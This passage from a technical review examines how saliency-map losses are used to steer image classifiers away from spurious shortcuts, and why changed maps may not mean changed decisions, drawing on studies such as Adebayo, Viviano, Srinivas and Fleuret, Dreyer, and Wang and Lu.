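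A larger first model did not reliably help. For the smallest second models trained with ERM, a larger first model widened the gap between ordinary and difficult data from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Robustness transferred best between models of similar size. This fits Bassi and colleagues' results, which were strong when the two networks had similar or identical architectures and much weaker when a small network copied CLIP.

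Cheng and colleagues also compared the networks layer by layer. The second model's layers resembled the corresponding layers of the first on ordinary data, but the resemblance weakened in the middle and later layers on difficult data. The second model had learned to imitate the first on the kind of data used for training, so its behaviour on other kinds of data was less certain.

They tried three remedies. Training data with fewer or weaker spurious correlations reduced the difference on difficult data from 7.3 points to 5.4. Distilling in several steps through models of intermediate size reduced it to 5.9, and starting the second model from the first one's weights reduced it to 6.5. Bassi and colleagues started from the first model's weights for the objects, so the map was not the only source of robustness there. However, the other forms of distillation started from the same weights and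 did worse.

Cheng and colleagues mainly studied distilling outputs, so their findings do not show that copied maps lose robustness in the same way. But a map loss also compares the two classifiers only on training images. If every waterbird in those images is on water, the loss never measures how the second classifier responds to a waterbird on land.

### Copying compared with avoiding

Copying a classifier's saliency map requires a classifier known to find the relevant region, while training a model to avoid the map requires one known to rely on the shortcut. Images in which the shortcut conflicts with the label can test either assumption, since a classifier worth copying should do well on them and one worth avoiding should do badly. For a guide like CLIP in GALS, the check is instead whether its maps mark the right object.

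When its assumption holds, copying a map gives the second classifier more information than avoiding one. A map to copy rules out every shortcut that the first classifier ignores, whereas a map to avoid rules out one shortcut and leaves the second classifier free to use another. On Coloured MNIST, with each digit always in its own colour in the training images, UnLearning from Experience reached 40% on digits without the colours, and explanation distillation reached 98.2% on digits in new colours. These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the test images differ and Bassi and colleagues' first classifier had already solved the task, while UnLearning from Experience doesn't use such a classifier.

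The two approaches can also be combined. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, start from the map of a classifier that may rely on a shortcut and ask a trusted model which parts of it are wrong. Their method, LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment, works as follows:

1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since it probably uses an easy shortcut there.
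2. Compute a saliency map $\Phi$ for each one and keep only the positive scores.
3. Group those scores into clusters by position.
4. Show a vision-language model the image, its label, the clusters and a short expert description of each class, and ask which clusters are irrelevant. A second prompt turns each answer into a verdict $R_j$, which is 1 for an irrelevant cluster and 0 otherwise.
5. Combine the verdicts into a mask and continue training the classifier with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty:

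$$A = \sum_j R_j\,\mathbf{1}[C = j]$$

Here $C$ gives the cluster to which each pixel belongs. An expert writes one description per class instead of marking every image.

Koebler and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, adding a hospital tag to half of the training images of healthy knees but only 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. As intended, selecting the most confident images turned up more tags: 56% of them contained one, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images. The table shows how the result depended on the vision-language model. Verdict accuracy is the share of clusters marked as spurious that contained part of a tag, so it does not count missed tags.

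| Model giving the verdicts | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

More accurate verdicts went with larger gains, but even GPT-4o-mini helped, although most of the clusters it marked contained no tag. Penalising harmless regions may do little damage if the classifier can still use the knee. The gain also depended on the shape of the clusters. When Segment Anything divided the images instead, GPT-4o's verdicts were still 87% accurate, but the gain fell to 11 points because the segments often joined the tag to part of the knee.

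Discarding images until all groups were equal in size improved accuracy on the worst group even more on the X-rays, but it lowered average accuracy considerably and required group labels. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages were the shortcut, LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment also improved accuracy on the worst group without lowering average accuracy. The vision-language model marked almost everything outside the lesion as irrelevant, whether or not a bandage was there. That works for a visible lesion with a clear boundary, but Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts cannot always describe what they look for, and that core and spurious features sometimes overlap in the image.

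## Whether a changed map means a changed decision

An explanation loss measures only maps, whether the second classifier is trained to match a map or to avoid one. Developers hope that a different map means a different basis for the decision. This works only if the map shows the shortcut when a classifier relies on it, and if training finds no easier way to change the map than giving up the shortcut.

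### Whether the map shows the shortcut

Researchers can test the first condition by building a shortcut into the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network predicted the matching class 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut.

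They then compared 15 kinds of saliency map with an ideal one that marks all of the background and none of the animal. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is about 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen kinds of map scored between 0.44 and 0.70, including the plain input gradient at 0.62. The other two, which use the square or the variance of gradients from noisy copies of the picture, scored below 0.08. Someone who already knows about a background shortcut can therefore see it in most kinds of map.

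The study also found that some saliency methods produce maps that hardly depend on the weights in a network's upper layers. These methods alter backpropagation so that mostly positive contributions pass through. If a classifier stopped using the background through changes to its upper layers alone, such a map would barely change.

False alarms are a further problem. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To test whether each model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. The table shows how closely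 input-gradient maps of pictures with a tag matched an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The differences are small, and on the dog photographs the model that ignored the tag had the better match. The first classifier's map may therefore mark a tag that the classifier doesn't use, and the second classifier's map may still mark a tag that the model has learned to ignore. None of the maps reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

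People did not make up for these weaknesses. In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues asked how strongly each person would recommend a model, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a model that relied on a planted cue, the median was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the picture, whether or not they had been warned about such cues. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores, which measure the model's response to a concept the user names, clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2.

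Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) describe one cause of misleading gradients, which they call feature leakage, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They made pictures from two blocks, one above the other, and put the informative pattern in either the top or the bottom block. An ordinary network's gradients also marked the empty block, because other pictures in the dataset had the pattern there.

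The reason is clear in a linear classifier, which needs weights on both blocks to recognise the pattern in both positions. Its gradient is those weights, whatever the picture shows. Shah and colleagues proved that a similar effect occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer. Leakage was much weaker in networks trained to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors.

For the two-classifier technique, leakage matters most when the shortcut's position varies between pictures. If a watermark can appear in any corner, the first classifier's gradients may mark all four corners of every picture. A penalty based on that map would discourage the second classifier from using corners without a watermark, or a bird that is in one.

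### Better maps without better decisions

Even an accurate saliency map helps only if improving the map also improves the classifier. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) set out to show that this happens, but found little evidence that it does.

The first experiment used artificial pictures labeled by the number of crosses, one or two. In the training pictures, the label also determined which bottom corner held a small box. In the test pictures, the box was in the opposite corner, and an ordinary network got every one wrong. Penalties that moved the map off the box also improved the predictions, so here the map was a good guide to the network's decisions. The exception was a network trained with everything outside the crosses scrambled, which did well on the test although its map still marked the box.

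The next two experiments used chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test set reversed both correlations. For the heart, the mask of relevant pixels was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and for pneumonia it was a set of boxes drawn by experts.

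The table gives the AUC (0.5 for random guessing) and the overlap between the mask and the highest-scoring pixels of the integrated-gradients map. GradMask penalises the gradient, at pixels outside the mask, of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's features for the full picture and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
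|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

ActDiff raised the AUC for pneumonia by 0.48 while the overlap fell. On the heart task, ActDiff had by far the best map, but the network trained on shuffled pictures had a slightly higher AUC. Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC across all their training runs on the X-rays.

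They suggest two reasons why a map may not show whether a network still uses a shortcut. First, a filter that the network learned from pixels inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it, so the map may mark irrelevant places even after the network has stopped using the shortcut. Second, a mask doesn't stop the network from using spurious features inside it. If one hospital's scanner produces higher contrast, that difference is also visible in the heart, so a network can have a perfect map and still recognise the hospital.

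The overlap between a map and the object is no substitute for accuracy on pictures where the shortcut fails. But the results do not show that maps are useless. The datasets were small, the correlations were extreme, and the overlaps for pneumonia were so low that differences between them mean little. Viviano and colleagues ask for more tests before anyone draws strong conclusions.

### How the map can change while the decision stays the same

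In some cases, a map can change completely without any change in the classifier's predictions. The softmax function turns a classifier's class scores, the logits $z_i$, into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what happens if one adds the same function $h(x)$ to every logit:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{h(x)}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{h(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \nabla_x\big(z_i + h(x)\big) = \nabla_x z_i + \nabla_x h(x)$$

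The common factor cancels, so the probabilities and the cross-entropy don't change for any input. But each logit's gradient changes by $\nabla h$, and $h$ can be any function.

In an invented example, $x_1$ is the amount of water in a picture and $x_2$ is the strength of the bird's waterbird features. Choosing $h = -3x_1$ removes the water from the waterbird logit:

| | Waterbird logit | Landbird logit | Difference | Waterbird logit's gradient for water |
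|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $3x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | $3x_1 + x_2$ | 3 |
| After | $x_2$ | $-3x_1$ | $3x_1 + x_2$ | 0 |

A squared penalty on that gradient falls from 9 to 0, even though the classifier depends on water exactly as before. For pictures of landbirds, a penalty on the correct label's logit would apply to $-3x_1$ instead, but a deep network can use a different $h$ for different pictures.

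*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. The alteration makes every logit depend strongly on the upper left corner of the network's last grid of features. Maps computed from the logits then highlight that corner whatever the picture shows, while maps computed from the probabilities don't change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that tampering isn't necessary, since two ordinary training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

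Training with an explanation loss can favor such a shift over giving up a predictive shortcut, because giving up the shortcut raises the cross-entropy on the training images, while adding $h$ leaves it unchanged. The last-layer version of UnLearning from Experience is partly vulnerable to this problem if its maps explain logits, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the maps without changing any prediction.

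Using probabilities instead of logits prevents the shift, but a classifier can then shrink its gradients by becoming more confident. With two classes, let $d = z_1 - z_2$ and let $p$ be the probability of the first class. Then

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla d, \qquad \nabla(\log p + \log(1-p)) = (1-2p)\,\nabla d$$

If $d = 3$ and its gradient for water is 3, then $\nabla p$ is about 0.14. Multiplying both logits by three changes no decisions but lowers $\nabla p$ to about 0.001. Dividing each map by its largest value, as in UnLearning from Experience, prevents this drop. The second gradient, which Ross and colleagues penalise, stays large for a confident classifier and vanishes only when the classifier is undecided. The simplest choice for two classes is $\nabla d$ itself, as in GradMask. Neither the shift nor greater confidence can bring $\nabla d$ to zero while the classifier still responds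 to water in that picture.

Networks can also learn to produce misleading maps without this trick. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training a network with an extra loss term that rewarded a false explanation. In one version, the term made Grad-CAM highlight a fixed part of the picture, such as its border, whatever the picture showed. The network's accuracy stayed about the same.

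To check whether the network's reasoning had changed along with its map, the researchers covered pixels in order of importance and recorded how much the prediction worsened. The altered network was still sensitive to the pixels that the original map had marked, so it was using much the same evidence as before.

Their extra term has the same form as an explanation loss but a different target, which doesn't mean that explanation losses generally produce false maps. Ross and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy on digits with misleading grey squares, which a change to the map alone cannot do. Higher accuracy on such pictures is therefore good evidence of a changed decision, unlike a cleaner map alone.

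### Penalties that hold around each image

A gradient describes the classifier only very near one picture. Suppose the brightness $t$ of a tag is 0 or 1 in every training picture and adds $3t^2 - 2t^3$ to the score. The slope is $6t(1-t)$, which is zero at both values. A gradient penalty on the tag is therefore zero for the whole training set, even though adding the tag raises the score by 1.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, produced this failure in a small network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant input close to each training point, but it curved between the points. Strong weight decay, which makes the whole function smoother, straightened the boundary, but it can also prevent a network from learning complicated core features.

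Their alternative penalises changed predictions instead of gradients. Given a mask $m$ of irrelevant pixels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x + \epsilon\odot m), y\big)$$

The second term changes each masked pixel by up to $\kappa$, in whatever way harms the prediction most. Finding the exact maximum is too hard for most networks, so the researchers either search for a harmful change step by step or use interval arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on the damage. In the tag example with $\kappa = 1$, the search can add or remove the whole tag, so the term would expose reliance on it.

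This works less well when many pixels are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear model with $D$ irrelevant inputs that all equal the label and one relevant input with noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant inputs instead of the worst-case change, the relevant input gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K = 100$, that weight is 0.5 for 100 irrelevant inputs and about 0.01 for 10,000.

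The worst-case search showed a similar limit on a version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy filled half of each picture. Worst-group accuracy was 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 51.4% with the search, and 95.8% with both, because the two losses compensated for each other's faults. The gradient penalty weakened the network's response to the whole picture, including the digit. A network trained with the interval version kept its response to the digit but still responded somewhat to the decoy.

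Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the worst point near each picture:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\|$$

If the search is allowed to change the tag's brightness by only 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.028. A penalty on predictions would then be very small, but the slope reaches 0.54. A small slope throughout the neighbourhood also limits how much the output can change there.

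Three methods approximate the maximum: one tries random changes, one searches step by step, and one calculates an upper bound. The table gives their worst-group accuracies. The plant photographs show healthy and diseased leaves, and the shortcut is the background. In the skin lesion images, the shortcut is the coloured patches beside some of the harmless lesions.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
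|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.39% | 52.53% | 51.66% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.43% | 64.80% | 63.00% |
| Heo and colleagues' combined loss | 88.05% | 75.97% | 70.91% |
| Robust penalty, random changes | 88.92% | 66.45% | 78.15% |
| Robust penalty, search | 89.51% | 79.20% | 66.65% |
| Robust penalty, upper bound | 94.70% | 82.25% | 71.52% |

Ghitu and colleagues report 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods, but the improvement varied widely between datasets. Judged by average accuracy, the best new variant made about 55% fewer errors than the best earlier method on Decoy MNIST, but only 8% fewer on the skin lesions. No variant was best on every dataset, and results for random changes on the plants had a standard deviation of 29 points. The upper bound was the most consistent, but they give no results for it on their text task or on ImageNet pictures, where they used larger networks.

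Ghitu and colleagues also trained with fewer masks and with deliberately corrupted ones. On Decoy MNIST, the upper-bound version did about as well with some of the masks as with all of them, and they conclude that the quality of the masks matters more than their number. Neither study took its masks from the unchecked map of a biased first classifier. Masks from such a map would probably be less exact, and a stricter penalty would also enforce their mistakes more strongly. If the map marked a bird by mistake, for example, the second classifier would find it harder to use the bird.

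### Features that share pixels

No mask can help when the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels, as the shape and colour of a digit do. If a pixel of a digit has a red value $r$ and a green value $g$, the sum $r + g$ shows whether a stroke is there, and the difference $r - g$ shows its colour.

| Classifier uses | Gradient for (red, green) | Largest absolute value | Sum over channels |
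|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Colour | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

If the map keeps only the largest absolute value across the channels, as Simonyan and colleagues do for display, the two classifiers' maps look identical. Their signed gradients are at right angles, so a penalty on the squared cosine between them could still distinguish the classifiers. This may be why UnLearning from Experience made some progress on Coloured MNIST. Grad-CAM, which eX2L uses, gives one value per location and so has no information about individual input channels.

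In real images, a single channel rarely reveals the spurious feature. A scanner's contrast, a camera's colour balance and a room's lighting change every pixel at once. The network may still represent the feature separately, with one combination of neurons responding to brightness and another to the shape of a bone.

### Penalising a direction inside the network

Dreyer and colleagues use this in RR-ClArC, a method that replaces the mask with a direction in a hidden layer. The developer labels some images as having the spurious feature ($t = 1$) or not ($t = 0$). Let $a(x)$ be the activations of the chosen layer, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ be averages over the labelled images. The direction is

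$$v = \sum_{x,t}\big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t - \bar t\big)$$

and the explanation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = \big(\nabla_a\tilde f(a(x))\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after that layer. The loss is zero if moving the activations slightly along $v$ leaves the output unchanged. Training freezes all layers up to the chosen one, so that $v$ keeps its meaning, and adjusts the rest.

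Anders and colleagues took their direction from the weights of a linear classifier that detects the spurious feature, but Dreyer and colleagues warn against this. Suppose one neuron responds to the spurious feature plus some noise, and a second neuron responds only to the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise, so the best detector has the weights (1, −1). But adding the spurious feature to a picture moves the activations along (1, 0). A network with the gradient (1, 1) relies on the feature, but the dot product of that gradient with (1, −1) is zero, so the penalty would not discourage this reliance.

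They measured this by adding the spurious feature to real images and comparing the actual change in activations with each candidate direction. In VGG-16, the cosine between $v$ and the average change was above 0.9, while directions from linear classifiers and other regression methods stayed below 0.6. A direction taken from the weights of a linear confounder classifier would have the same problem.

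With several classes, the method multiplies each class output by a random sign and adds the results before taking the gradient. If $g_i$ is the slope of output $i$ along $v$, the expected penalty is $\sum_i g_i^2$, which is zero only if no output is sensitive to the feature. Without the random signs, slopes of 1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird" would cancel. Developers can also apply the penalty to a single class, so that a time stamp can stop counting as evidence for "tench", a kind of fish, but still count as evidence for "digital clock".

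Two of their tests used features that cover the whole image. In one class of hand X-rays, they brightened some images. In one class of skin lesion images, they hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where people can hardly see it. The table gives accuracy when every test image contained the added feature. Ross and colleagues' method, the pixel penalty, needed a mask that covered the entire image.

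| Network | Brightness: uncorrected | Pixel penalty | RR-ClArC | Hidden bits: uncorrected | Pixel penalty | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 46.3% | 47.9% | 74.2% | 56.8% | 61.1% | 71.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3% | 49.6% | 70.3% | 62.9% | 68.7% | 75.6% |

RR-ClArC was far better than the pixel penalty in every case. It added about 20% to the training time of VGG-16, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty, because it only has to work back to the hidden layer. However, it sometimes lowered accuracy on unaltered images, for example from 84.2% to 78.7% for EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues attribute such losses to core features that partly share the penalised direction, so features can overlap inside the network as well as in the pixels.

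### Changing the cue itself

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier uses a cue is to change the cue and observe the output. For a picture $x$ and an edited copy $x^{\setminus q}$ without the cue $q$, the effect on the score of the predicted class $c$ is

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

This test uses no gradient, and it measures the effect of a real change in the input rather than an infinitely small one. Adding the cue works too, as in the test Adebayo and colleagues used to decide which of their models relied on a tag. On Waterbirds, you can put the same bird on water and on land and compare the outputs. If the second classifier uses the background in reverse, "waterbird" becomes less probable on water, so the comparison shows this reliance where a Grad-CAM map does not.

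The output should be a probability or a difference between logits. In the earlier example with two logits, removing the water lowers the waterbird logit by 3 before the shift but doesn't change it after the shift, even though the two classifiers are equivalent.

Removing one cue at a time can also miss a shortcut. If a classifier predicts "waterbird" when it detects either water or reeds, removing only the water from a picture with both does not change the prediction. Developers therefore need to remove suspected cues both individually and together. As with masking, the edit must not leave traces of its own.

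Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, extend the test to the inside of the network. They run a classifier on a picture with the cue and on a copy without it. At a chosen layer, they take the activations at the cue's location from the second run, insert them into the first, and let the first run continue. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{l,c}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

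where $z_{l,c}$ is the score after the exchange at layer $l$. Suppose the waterbird score is 5 with the lake and 2 without it. If an exchange in an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, $W_l$ is 0.9. If the same exchange in a late layer lowers it only to 4.5, $W_l$ is about 0.17, so most of the lake's influence has already reached other parts of the picture's representation.

The study calls the point after which $W_l$ stays low "lock-in". Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of the tested pictures from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, typically between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. The study's subtitle refers to cues that classifiers keep using "after they are removed", meaning removed from a hidden layer. Removing the cue from the input picture removes its effect by definition, since that is the effect the formula measures.

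Lock-in is a problem for coarse maps such as Grad-CAM, which assign importance to locations in the last convolutional layer. By that layer, the cells over the bird may contain information about the lake. The decision could then depend on the lake even if the map is centred on the bird, so an explanation loss that moves the map onto the bird might leave the shortcut in place. Wang and Lu tested ordinarily trained classifiers, so they did not measure how often this happens after training with such a loss.

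They also use the finding to correct classifiers, with a method called Evidence Reset. For each picture, it predicts a suitable layer before lock-in and, at that layer, replaces the activations at the cue's location with an estimate of their values without the cue. Averaged over two networks, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Using the best single layer for every picture gave 91.4% and 73.9%, so most of the gain came from replacing the activations and a smaller part from choosing the layer for each picture. Unlike a second classifier trained to ignore the cue, the method needs a mask of the cue for every new picture.
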